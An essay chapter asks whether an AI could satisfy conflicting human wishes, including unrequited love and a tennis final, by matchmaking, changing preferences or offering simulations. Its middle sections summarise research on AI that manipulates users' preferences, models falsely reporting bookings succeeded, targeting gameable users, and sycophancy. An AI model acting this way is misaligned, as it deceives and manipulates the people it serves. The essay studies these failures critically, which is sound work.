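Raj is now with Uma, Paul with Vera, and Quentin with Wendy. The matching is *stable*, meaning that no man and woman would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. Paul would prefer Uma, but Uma is with Raj, her first choice. Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always ends in a stable matching when there are equal numbers of men and women.

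In a stable matching, no two people would leave their partners for each other, but people may still miss out on their first choice. Only Uma and Vera got theirs, and Quentin and Wendy ended up together although each had ranked the other last. No other matching could have done much better. Paul wants Uma most, Uma wants Raj, Raj wants Vera, and Vera wants Paul. No two people are each other's first choice, so at most one person in each couple can get their first choice, and at least three of the six must miss out. Ana could also miss out on Ben in a stable matching, since he would not leave his partner for her even though she would leave hers for him.

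Who proposes matters a good deal in larger groups. If rankings are random, each proposal goes to a more or less random person, and the procedure ends once everyone on the receiving side has had an offer. This is like buying random cards one at a time until you have a complete set, which takes about 7,500 purchases for a set of 1,000. So with 1,000 people on each side, each proposer makes about seven or eight proposals on average and ends up with roughly their seventh or eighth choice. The people who wait for proposals end up, on average, with someone below their hundredth choice.

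Real preferences are not random. Finkel and Baumeister describe how most people are attracted to the most desirable partners they meet but end up with someone about as desirable as themselves. Before that, they tend to "fall upward", which means falling in love with more desirable people who then reject them. If everyone ranked potential partners identically, there would again be only one couple who ranked each other first, and everyone else would be in love with one of those two. Local shortages also matter. When a major war leaves too few men, women may have to accept partners they would once have turned down.

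Other departures from the model make mutual love easier. People tend to be attracted to those similar to them, and if Ana is similar to Ben, Ben is similar to Ana, so their preferences are more likely to match than random ones. People's feelings also grow or fade as they get to know a few others, whereas the model gives each person a fixed ranking of a thousand strangers. This is presumably why 70% of the students had experienced equal love within two years, far more than would be expected if preferences were random.

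The model also assumes two separate sides, which doesn't fit people looking for a partner of their own sex. In a single pool, there may be no stable matching. Suppose Ann's first choice is Ben, Ben's is Cal, and Cal's is Ann, and all three rank a fourth person last. Whoever is paired with the fourth person would rather be with either of the other two, and one of those two would leave their partner for them.

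An AI could therefore do a lot for people who want to love someone who loves them back. It could notice promising matches they would have missed and introduce people who would never otherwise have met. But Ana wants Ben in particular, and a better match with somebody else would satisfy her only if she stopped wanting him.

### Is unrequited love worth having?

Kolodny dismisses unrequited love as "futile pining" (quoted in Protasi). He thinks people admire it partly because they admire perseverance against the odds, and partly because Romanticism gave them a taste for unruly emotions. Protasi replies that unrequited love can be as genuine and valuable as love that is returned. Luvell is not unruly and behaves much as any other lover does. He is sad when Belo is sad, tries to help when Belo is struggling, and is jealous of Belo's wife.

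Protasi thinks such love is valuable because it is "disinterested", meaning that Luvell's appreciation of Belo does not depend on Belo loving him back, although Luvell longs for that. He has seen something precious in Belo and given him a special place in his life without demanding the same in return.

Her other main example is Luigi, an imaginary butler to the actress Brigitte Bardot. He has loved Bardot for years without any illusions about his chances, and she barely knows him. Since they have no loving relationship to give him reasons to love Bardot in particular, Protasi needs to explain why he has reasons to love her and not just any charming film star. She argues that he loves qualities that depend partly on his own point of view, such as Bardot's beauty and charm as they appear to him after years of watching her closely. He also found his previous employer, Sophia Loren, very charming,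 but that does not make the two women interchangeable to him.

Protasi concedes that the ideal kind of love is returned and that unrequited love is usually less resilient. She also grants that people who care about being loved back have reason to try to fall out of love.

The people who are loved in her examples also have it unusually easy. Belo suspects nothing and Bardot has never noticed, so neither has to feel guilty or fend anyone off. But Ben knows how Ana feels. The rejectors in the study by Wotman and colleagues often felt guilty or pestered, so whatever value there was in the love they turned down, it also burdened them.

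Even if Protasi is right about the value of Ana's love, Ana still doesn't have what she wants. Likewise, Luvell longs for Belo to love him back, and no amount of disinterested appreciation gives him that. But if Ana's love is valuable, an AI that removed it would take away something good along with the pain.

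## Could an AI remove the conflict by changing what people want?

If an AI can't give both players the title, or give Ana Ben's unprompted love, it might change what people want instead. If Dana stopped caring about the title once she had lost it, or Ana fell out of love with Ben, that wish would no longer be unmet. The AI might be able to do this without lying, but many people would still feel that it had cheated.

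### Scoring a loser who no longer cares

Suppose Carla and Dana each value winning at 1 and losing at 0, and the AI can try to persuade the loser to stop caring who won. The attempt works with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the loser has no complaint about the result, so the AI gives her a score of 1.

Suppose Carla wins and the AI goes by the preferences people have at the end. If it tries to persuade Dana after the match, Carla scores 1 and Dana scores 1 with probability 0.9, so the expected total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it leaves Dana alone, the total is 1. As long as trying has no downside, persuasion gives the higher expected total even if it works one time in a hundred.

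The score can also depend on who loses. If attempts to persuade Carla had a success rate of only 0.5, a win for Carla would still score 1.9, but a win for Dana would score 1.5. An AI that could influence the match would then have a reason to help Carla win, because Dana is easier to persuade.

If the AI goes by the preferences people had at the start, persuasion gains nothing. Dana wanted to win and lost, so the total is 1 whatever she thinks about it now. But this rule also ignores changes of mind that happen without persuasion. Suppose nobody tries to persuade Dana, and she takes a year off, coaches some children, and discovers that she would rather coach than win any tournament.

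| What happens after the final | Score by final preferences | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves Dana alone and she still minds | 1 | 1 |
| The AI tries to talk Dana out of caring | 1.9 | 1 |
| Dana discovers coaching for herself | 2 | 1 |

Dana's year of coaching was worthless judging by her initial preferences, and barely better than the AI's attempt to persuade her judging by her final ones. Neither rule can distinguish ordinary growth from persuasion, because neither depends on how her preferences changed.

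Scoring the AI by people's initial preferences doesn't reliably protect Ben either. Ana initially wants Ben to love her, so the AI could raise its score by making him do so, unless he initially objected strongly enough to outweigh her wish.

### Reward functions that an AI can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) puts this problem in a general mathematical form. Many AI systems learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and their designers usually assume that a single, fixed reward function determines how good each action is. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects her judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can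 change θ as well as the outside world.

Anyone who designs an AI for such a person has to decide which θ to use when evaluating what the AI does. Here *r*(θ, *t*) is the reward that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step *t*. The AI could maximise the sum of these rewards using the θ she starts with (initial reward), the θ she ends with (final reward), or the θ she has at each step (real-time reward).

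In one of the paper's examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. The total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is the best policy in any interaction longer than two steps. Under final reward, converting Bob is best even in a single step, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Under initial reward, the AI leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it will keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changes his mind.

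Maximising initial reward can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that maximises initial reward will coax him into becoming a poet and keep him one even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems resemble these cases. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising real-time reward, since a user clicks on what she wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them.

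Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. It rules out slow manipulation but still allows clickbait, which gains a click now and loses trust later. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait but makes slow manipulation worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible states of mind. They prove that an AI maximising real-time reward will influence her if it plans far enough ahead and she would give a higher average reward in the long run once influenced.

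Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One judges outcomes by the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. It would give Dana's coaching full credit if she would have discovered coaching anyway, but not if she discovered it only because the AI suggested it. They find that every objective either rewards undesirable influence in some case or is so cautious that the AI can hardly act.

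This result assumes that the AI knows every reward function, so understanding people better would not remove the difficulty. The answer may not be in the mathematics at all, because the same numbers could describe Bob as a boy who hates piano lessons and comes to love them, and the AI's influence would then look like good teaching.

### What do systems trained on approval do?

There is some experimental evidence that training an AI to please people can lead it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. The training covered 128,000 opening situations, in which users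 talked about a personal problem, tried to book something, asked whether to do something harmful, or discussed politics. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool produced an error, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them so, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. The researchers then used another model to screen harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to discourage people from taking the trip instead, with remarks like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It couldn't book the trip, so it got better ratings by making users want it less, which is very close to talking Dana out of caring.

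The researchers also varied how many users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them in habits such as drug use and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An AI that put the more persuadable player at a disadvantage in the final would be doing something similar.

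Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety data to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The researchers simulated the users in this experiment and built weaknesses into them, so it doesn't measure how many real users are gameable. But it does show that a model can learn to find and exploit such weaknesses within a few rounds of ordinary training, without anyone intending it. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

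Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is milder and better documented in real products. It wins approval by changing what people believe about themselves or their opinions, usually without changing what they want. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for people's well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on moral conflicts and found that the models supported whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. If Carla and Dana fell out over a line call and each asked such a model who was right, it might well agree with both, and they would feel better but still disagree.

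Recent work makes training with human preferences look doubtful as a general explanation for flattery, though many researchers have blamed it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models had already reached at least 92% of the flattery score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In SmolLM3, flattery in personal advice rose from 41% to 77% when the model learned to imitate example answers, then fell slightly to 74% with preference training.

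*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also found that people only weakly prefer agreeable answers. In three sets of human ratings, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Models also became more flattering for other reasons. When the researchers trained a small model using an automated judge, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often if the judge rewarded qualities like supportiveness than if the judge played them down. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, so a system that knows more about its user may flatter her more.

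All these systems are very different from the AI imagined here. They learn from ratings and example answers, which are only rough evidence of what people want. A user who doesn't know that her booking failed, for example, may give a top rating to a false report that it succeeded. The imagined AI knows what people want without needing ratings, so it would not confuse approval with satisfaction. But the calculation about Dana did not depend on that confusion. If the AI judged itself by final preferences, it would have a reason to persuade her to change hers even if it understood her perfectly.

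### May an AI correct people's goals?

Goetz considered having an AI change what his status-seekers want, but rejected the idea. He was willing to grant that some of them had picked up a bad habit of seeking for its own sake something that was once only useful. But he thought an AI that re-educated them would be bad and unfriendly. He said that people who work on friendly AI insist that an AI must never change its top-level goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. The AI's top-level goal is to preserve human top-level goals, so protecting it so carefully would be pointless if the AI began by correcting ours. Anyone who says that status isn't really a top-level goal has to explain how the AI can tell real top-level goals from apparent ones.

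Goetz's appeal to consistency isn't very convincing. We want a doctor to stay committed to her patient's interests, but the patient can still change his mind about what matters to him. Goetz's demand for a way to identify mistaken goals is harder to answer. An AI's inability to satisfy everyone who wants to win makes that wish inconvenient, but doesn't show that it's mistaken.

An early reader of Goetz replied that people rightly persuade each other to adopt goals that everyone can achieve. For example, a father tells his daughter that she can enjoy a match she loses, and Ana's friends tell her that there are other men. But the reader did not want an AI to hold such conversations with people all over the world.

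It matters whether an AI or a friend does the persuading. Ana can argue with her friends, and they will probably disagree with each other, whereas a single AI could push millions of people in the same direction. Friends also aren't very good at persuasion, which leaves room for her own judgement. That makes the AI's 90% success rate suspicious. If its remarks would make nearly anyone who lost out stop caring, they would probably work just as well on someone who had good reason to care.

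But an AI can't avoid all influence on what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences change with age, mood and circumstances, and that people form many of them during interactions that seem only to reveal them. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the one they chose more. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. If Dana talks to an AI every day, it will affect what she wants, even if they only discuss her serve. Goetz's rule could forbid an AI from setting out to change people's goals, but any useful AI would still affect them somewhat.

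### When is it healthy to give up a desire?

People give up desires without an AI's help, and not always for good reasons. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's *adaptive*, because they shift to fit what is available. The shift happens without the person noticing and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasted this with "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Both can leave a person wanting only what she can have, so an AI that checked only whether her final preferences were satisfied could not tell them apart.

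Elster thought that sour grapes tend to make people think less of what they can't have, whereas character planning tends to make them think more of what they can have. Dana sounds like the fox if she says that the tournament was second-rate anyway, but healthier if she says that winning would have been wonderful and that she loves coaching.

Elster also distinguished adapting from learning. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If she prefers the country again as soon as she moves back, she had only got used to the city. If she has tried both and still prefers the city, she has probably learned something about what suits her. If Dana longs for the title again as soon as she has another chance at it, perhaps she was only coping. This test is at best a rough guide, since it can be sensible to set a hope aside while there is no chance of fulfilling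 it and take it up again later.

Elster argued mainly against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people have stopped wanting what an unjust arrangement denies them, their contentment does not make the arrangement just. This is a serious objection to letting an AI adjust desires. The people with the most unmet wants are often those with the least, so an AI that measured success by the preferences people ended up with might do best by making poor people content with poverty.

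Giving up a wish is easier to defend when nobody could grant it. The tennis final isn't unjust, and no reform could let both players win. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them on reflection. By this standard, Dana could reasonably stop wanting last year's title. Ana's wish isn't impossible in the same way, but she has good evidence that Ben won't come to love her, and she may lose years by waiting.

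### What if Ana asks for help?

Ana may be tired of loving Ben and ask the AI to help her stop. She then has a preference about her own preferences, because she wants Ben but also wants to stop wanting him. If the AI helps her, it satisfies the second wish, so she gains even by the preferences she started with. Her wish for Ben's love was never satisfied, but nobody tricked her into giving it up.

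Carla and Dana could arrange something similar before the final. Suppose both ask the AI to help the loser get over it, and both rate losing and getting over it at 0.3, and losing and brooding at 0. By their initial preferences, the expected total rises from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27. This is less than 1.9 because, before the match, both players still think that losing painlessly is much worse than winning. Some players would refuse the offer, perhaps because dreading defeat motivates them to train.

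People have tried to cure love since ancient times, with remedies such as bloodletting, exercise and drinking plenty of water. *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues, 2013) considers drugs that might weaken it. The paper argues that taking them voluntarily could be justified in the right conditions, and that withholding them would sometimes be inhumane. Its cases include people who still love a violent partner and people whose unrequited love leads to despair or suicidal thoughts. *Chemical Breakups*, a chapter on similar cases, envisages combining the drug with psychological and social support.

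The case for treating ordinary heartbreak is less obvious. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that some suffering in love can help people grow, and treatment would also deprive Ana of whatever value Protasi sees in unrequited love. But Ana can judge better than the AI whether her love is worth the pain.

A request for help isn't always made freely, either. Earp and colleagues describe a newspaper report that ultra-Orthodox students in Israel received psychiatric drugs to suppress their sexual feelings, at the request of rabbis and marriage counsellors. They also point out that a list of dangerous loves drawn up in 1950s America would have included interracial love. Ana's friends may just be tired of hearing about Ben. *The Medicalization of Love* reports that several commentators agreed with the argument for such drugs in particular cases, but some also wanted to consider the wider social consequences.

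No drug can yet reliably end love. *Refuting Six Misconceptions about Romantic Love* argues that a safe and effective one is not close, because scientists are only beginning to learn which brain chemicals are involved in different kinds of love.

The closest thing to a trial tested a treatment for the pain of betrayal. *Treatment of adjustment disorder stemming from romantic betrayal using memory reactivation* (Lonergan, Saumier and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 61 people who were still badly distressed after a long-term partner had cheated on them or suddenly left. After a four-week wait, participants had five weekly sessions. They took propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of stress hormones, an hour before each session. They wrote an account of the betrayal at the first session and read it aloud at later ones. The idea is that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable,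 so the drug can weaken its emotional force before the brain stores it again.

Symptoms such as intrusive thoughts barely changed during the wait (an effect size of 0.01 standard deviations) but fell sharply during treatment (1.44), and the improvement lasted at least four months. This is a very large effect, but the trial had no placebo group, so some of the improvement may have come from writing about the betrayal, getting regular attention, or expecting to get better. In an earlier trial of a similar treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the drug did better than a placebo. Lonergan and colleagues measured distress, not love, so some participants may have felt much better while still loving the person who hurt them, which might be enough for Ana.

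The AI could start with things that are easier to undo, such as hiding Ben's photos from Ana and helping her spend time with other people. Even then, it might have to choose between her earlier and later requests. Suppose she tells the AI on Monday to hide the photos whatever she says later, and on Friday she begs to see them. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* considers using drugs to bind oneself in advance, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The AI has good reason to follow Monday's request if Ana foresaw Friday's plea and asked the AI to ignore it. That reason is weaker if she asked for something permanent, because she could not undo it if she later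 changed her mind.

### Tests for legitimate influence

A person's consent does little to justify changing their preferences if the AI engineered that consent. Researchers have therefore proposed more general tests for when an AI may influence what people want.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the AI should follow a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the AI should choose one that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another. They call this objective ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability").

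If the AI talks Dana out of caring, she will not object afterward, but she might object beforehand. In the calculation above, she rated defeat at 0 whether or not the AI changed her mind, so persuasion would pass the test. But that calculation left out how she felt about being changed, which decides the case. If she would hate being talked out of her ambition, persuasion would fail. If she had asked for help, she would rate persuasion above doing nothing.

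The problem is that any possible version of Dana can veto the AI's help. A very powerful AI could turn her into almost anyone, including someone who would have hated any help at all, and that version's objection alone would rule out helping her. The test therefore becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many situations only doing nothing would pass.

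Kanwal and Tran think that this makes the test too cautious to be useful, since influence is normal and often good. In their proposal, the AI tries to improve people's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the AI must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who she is and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she must not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
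- *Bounded influence*: her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the AI must not increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Suppose the AI talks Dana out of caring about the tournament, using only true remarks, such as that few people remember who won it ten years ago. Her inner conflict may well ease, because her ambition no longer competes with her family life. She endorses the change afterward, but she judges it by the preferences the AI gave her, which is the same weakness final reward had. The AI hasn't made her more mistaken about the facts. It already knows what she wants, so the constraint about uncertainty hardly applies.

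That leaves only bounded influence to stop it, and Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the limits should be. They also don't settle on a baseline, which might be what would have happened without the AI or, in education, with a human tutor. If we compared the AI with a good sports psychologist, a consoling chat would probably pass, but a campaign that worked on nine losers out of ten might not.

Bounded influence could also block the help Ana asked for. Falling out of love is a big change, and if the limit is measured from how she would have felt without the AI, more effective help is more likely to exceed it. Kanwal and Tran recognise a similar problem with addiction, where leaving people's preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. A possible solution is to let Ana raise the limit herself, as long as the AI had not steered her into asking and she could stop partway through.

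The rough test for winning Ben over also applies here, which is whether the plan would still work if the person knew about it. Ana's treatment would probably pass, since she asked for it and knows what it is for. Dana might still find an honest argument convincing after learning why the AI made it. But a remark would probably move her less if the AI told her it chose those words because they make nine out of ten losers stop caring.

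## Would a simulated victory or an artificial lover be enough?

If the AI won't change what Dana wants, it could make her believe she got it. Suppose Carla wins the final and the AI convinces Dana that Dana herself won. Both then feel like champions, and neither has had to give up her ambition.

To keep up a lie this big, the AI would have to make sure that Dana found her own name in the record books and that everyone she met, including Carla, played along. It might be easier to move Dana into a simulated world where she had won. To treat the players equally, the AI could move both of them before the match and let each beat a simulated opponent. But then neither would win the real final, so the AI would grant neither player's wish when it could have granted one.

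The AI imagined here does not deceive anyone, so it could not do any of this without the players' knowledge. But they might ask for it themselves if believing you have won is as good as winning.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment about this in 1974. *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or "loving someone and being loved in return". You would plug in for life and not remember having done so. Friendly aliens run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody outside needs your help. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

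According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter to well-being, so a simulated title is as good for Dana as a real one if it feels the same. Subjective desire-satisfactionism has the same implication, because it holds that people benefit from *believing* they have what they want. On the standard desire theory, Dana is worse off with the simulated title, since she wanted to win the tournament and didn't. Forrester's theory, on which people benefit from a satisfied desire only while they are aware of it, also favors the real title, because Dana can't be aware of a victory that never happened.

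On the standard theory, though, the machine isn't bad for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some people want to plug in, and on this theory their lives would go better inside. If someone's desires were only about her own experiences, it would make no difference which of these desire theories was true. So if Carla wants only the feeling of hitting the winning shot in front of a roaring crowd, the machine can satisfy her completely, and it can do the same for Dana. Their desires conflict only because each wants to have actually beaten the other.

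### What do people choose?

Most people say they would stay out of the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's original version to 79 first-year university students, and 84% preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter description and found that 71% preferred reality.

Their reasons were not always about reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who rejected Weijers's machine had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as people do in the 1974 version. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople. The machinery itself may also put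 people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that more people were willing to take a pill that produces pleasant experiences than to enter the machine.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, the philosopher Felipe de Brigard (2010) suspected that people were mainly attached to the life they already had. He therefore reversed the choice, telling students that they were already in a machine and could leave. When he said that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. When he said nothing about their real life, they split almost evenly, and telling them that they were really rich artists in Monaco made little difference. If people cared about reality above all, far more of them should have chosen to leave. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an unwarranted preference for things to stay as they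 are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible explanation.

These groups were small, and the reversed story changes more than the starting point. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the reversed story treats relationships differently than Nozick's story does. Anyone who leaves de Brigard's machine also loses everyone she thinks she knows, so she might stay for her friends and not out of inertia.

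Weijers tried to design a choice with no status quo. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that most of his best experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. Students said which would be best for him, leaving aside his effect on other people. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% chose the machine. In an earlier round, 60% chose it when Boris had already spent half his life there, compared with 48% when he was simply offered a place.

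These experiments undermine the old claim that almost everyone values reality over pleasant illusion. They are less helpful in deciding what to do for Ana. A student who thinks the machine would be best for Boris may still not want it for himself, and an AI that serves people's preferences has to go by what they want. It also can't dismiss a preference by calling it status quo bias. Ana's love for Ben is an attachment to someone who happens to be in her life already, and if that made it a bias, most friendships would be biases too.

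### One universe per person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes resolving conflicts between people's values by giving everyone something like an experience machine. He divides aligning AI with humanity into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result.

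Yampolskiy assumes that somebody will solve the problem of learning each person's values, and he leaves aside how to represent them in a computer. He is interested in the problem of combining them, which he thinks is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. His solution is not to combine them at all:

1. Each person gets a simulated universe, detailed enough that nobody could tell it from the physical one.
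2. A superintelligent AI runs that universe and keeps adjusting it to what its user would want if she knew more and thought better.
3. The other inhabitants can be like the background characters in a video game, behaving as people do without being conscious.
4. Another superintelligence runs the physical world, keeps the computers safe and shares out resources among the universes.

Each AI has only one user, so it never has to weigh one person's values against another's. Resources might not be a serious obstacle. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such universes. A user can also choose a universe with danger, injustice or fierce competition, so Carla could face opponents who push her to her limits and often beat her.

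People could enter as digital copies of their minds, or stay in their bodies while robots looked after them. Either way, Yampolskiy thinks users should probably "forget" that they are not in the physical world, because they might otherwise develop solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. This could be a serious problem for someone who knew that everyone she met was a background character.

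Yampolskiy lists other advantages. Users could undo actions they regretted, and an AI that went wrong would damage only its own universe. The second advantage is doubtful if the AIs share a design, because they might all go wrong in the same way.

He also admits the scheme would not suit everyone. Some people have extreme preferences, such as wanting to stop others from living as they choose, and they might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. But he says the arrangement is strictly better for all possible agents except those who value making things worse for others, and he calls a personal universe "a place where virtually everyone can be happy".

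This exception is too narrow. Carla might count as one of the people he has in mind, since she wants to win, and if she does, Dana doesn't get what she wants. But Ana doesn't want anyone to be worse off. She wants Ben to love her, and Ben is in another universe, so no change to her own universe could give her what she wants. The same is true of a mother who wants her son to be happy, or a scientist who wants to cure real patients, because whether their desires are satisfied depends on what happens to particular people outside the simulation.

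Whether Ana or Carla would be satisfied therefore depends on what each wants, and whether she would *feel* satisfied also depends on what she knows:

| | She wants the experience | She wants to beat, or be loved by, the real person |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows the world is simulated** | Satisfied, unless knowing spoils the experience | Not satisfied, and she knows it |
| **She has forgotten** | Satisfied | Not satisfied, but she feels satisfied |

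Forgetting helps most in the bottom right corner, where the person's wish is unmet but she doesn't realise it. It makes a disappointed person content without giving her what she wanted, as the lie about the final would for Dana.

A victory in a simulated world can be real. If Carla and Dana put on headsets and played a virtual final, the winner would really have beaten her rival, just as people really win at online chess, but her rival would still have lost. Yampolskiy allows people to share a universe if they can agree on a set of values for it. He accepts that it would suit each of them less well than a private one, and gives them a "divorce" option in case it doesn't work out. If Ana and Ben shared a universe, he could spend time with her and would be protected by the option to leave, but he still might not love her, so her preference could remain unsatisfied.

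### Can you agree to be deceived?

Ana might choose to forget that Ben is simulated. Suppose she understands exactly what the AI is offering and would rather spend her life feeling loved by a simulated Ben than missing the real one. The AI would then sustain a false belief, but at her request, much as a friend might help you forget the ending of a film so that you can enjoy it again.

She would get her favourite of the futures available to her, which is worth something. But her wish for the real Ben to love her would still be unmet, since she can prefer an illusion to heartache and still prefer the real thing to both.

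The request is less troubling if it is temporary. *Book Review*, an essay on Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes hypothetical people who are tired of perfect bliss and spend a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of their previous lives. Afterwards, they could say whether they were glad they went. Ana could try a simulated year, although she might find it painful to learn afterwards that Ben had never been there. If she goes in for life and forgets that she did, she won't know there is anything to reconsider, and the AI could offer her a way out only by telling her the truth.

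If Ana leaves for a private universe, her mother and friends also lose her. They presumably want to see her, not a simulation of her. The AI could give them a simulated Ana, but that would be an ordinary lie unless they also agreed to forget.

### Equal shares and trade

Another early reader of Goetz suggested a simpler way to avoid merging everyone's values, which is to divide the universe into equal parts, arrange each part as one person wants it, and let people trade. Nobody would have to live in a simulation or forget anything.

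Trade is important to the idea because it deals with some of the wishes people have about each other. If Carla wants a weekly match against Dana and Dana would rather go sailing, Carla can offer some of her coastline in return. Dana will accept only if she prefers the bargain to sailing undisturbed. Trade therefore seems to guarantee that everyone does at least as well as they could by keeping to themselves.

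But the guarantee holds only for people who care about nothing outside their own part. Suppose Ana, Ben and Elena each get a third of the universe, and each rates life without trade at 10. Ben and Elena then agree to live together, which raises both their ratings to 13. Ana has made no bargain and still owns everything she started with, but she wanted to be the one Ben loved, and her rating falls to 7. Only a veto over Ben and Elena's relationship could protect her, and giving her one would be a terrible idea.

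Some things also lose their value when people buy them. Carla could offer Dana half a galaxy to lose the final, and Dana might well accept. Carla would have the trophy, but she wanted to beat Dana in a real contest. Ana could pay Ben to have dinner with her every Friday, or even to marry her, and he might faithfully do it, but the payment wouldn't make him love her.

Dividing the universe equally would still make most people much better off. Even a tiny fraction of it could provide a good house, a long life and as much tennis as they wanted.

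### Would a copy of Ben be enough?

The simulated Ben considered so far could have been a crude imitation, but a powerful AI might be able to make an exact copy, with his memories, sense of humour and fondness for Ana. Yampolskiy mentions copying people at different points in their lives and giving each copy its own universe.

Ben does not love Ana, so an exact copy of him would not love her either. The AI would have to alter the copy to make him love her, and his love would then not be his own response to her, just as Ben's would not be if the AI altered Ben.

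The AI could instead make many exact copies of Ben, place them in different circumstances, and wait for one to fall in love with her on his own. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one of 300 copies falls in love with her is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, three would. The other 297 would be conscious men with Ben's memories, created for a test they didn't know about, and the AI would then have to find lives for them.

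Ana may not accept the copy of Ben who loves her. He remembers the day they met, but he wasn't there in the ordinary sense. Philosophers who think a person survives wherever his memories and character continue might say that the copy has as good a claim to be her old friend as the original has. On that view, one continuation of Ben really does love her. Ana might find this convincing, or she might think of the original Ben, who is at home and still only fond of her. The AI can't settle this for her by making the copy more accurate.

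Ben should have a say too. He might refuse, since most people would object to somebody making hundreds of copies of them. If he agreed, it might be because he assumed that *he* would carry on with his normal life while someone else woke up in Ana's universe, but the man who woke up there would remember assuming the same thing.

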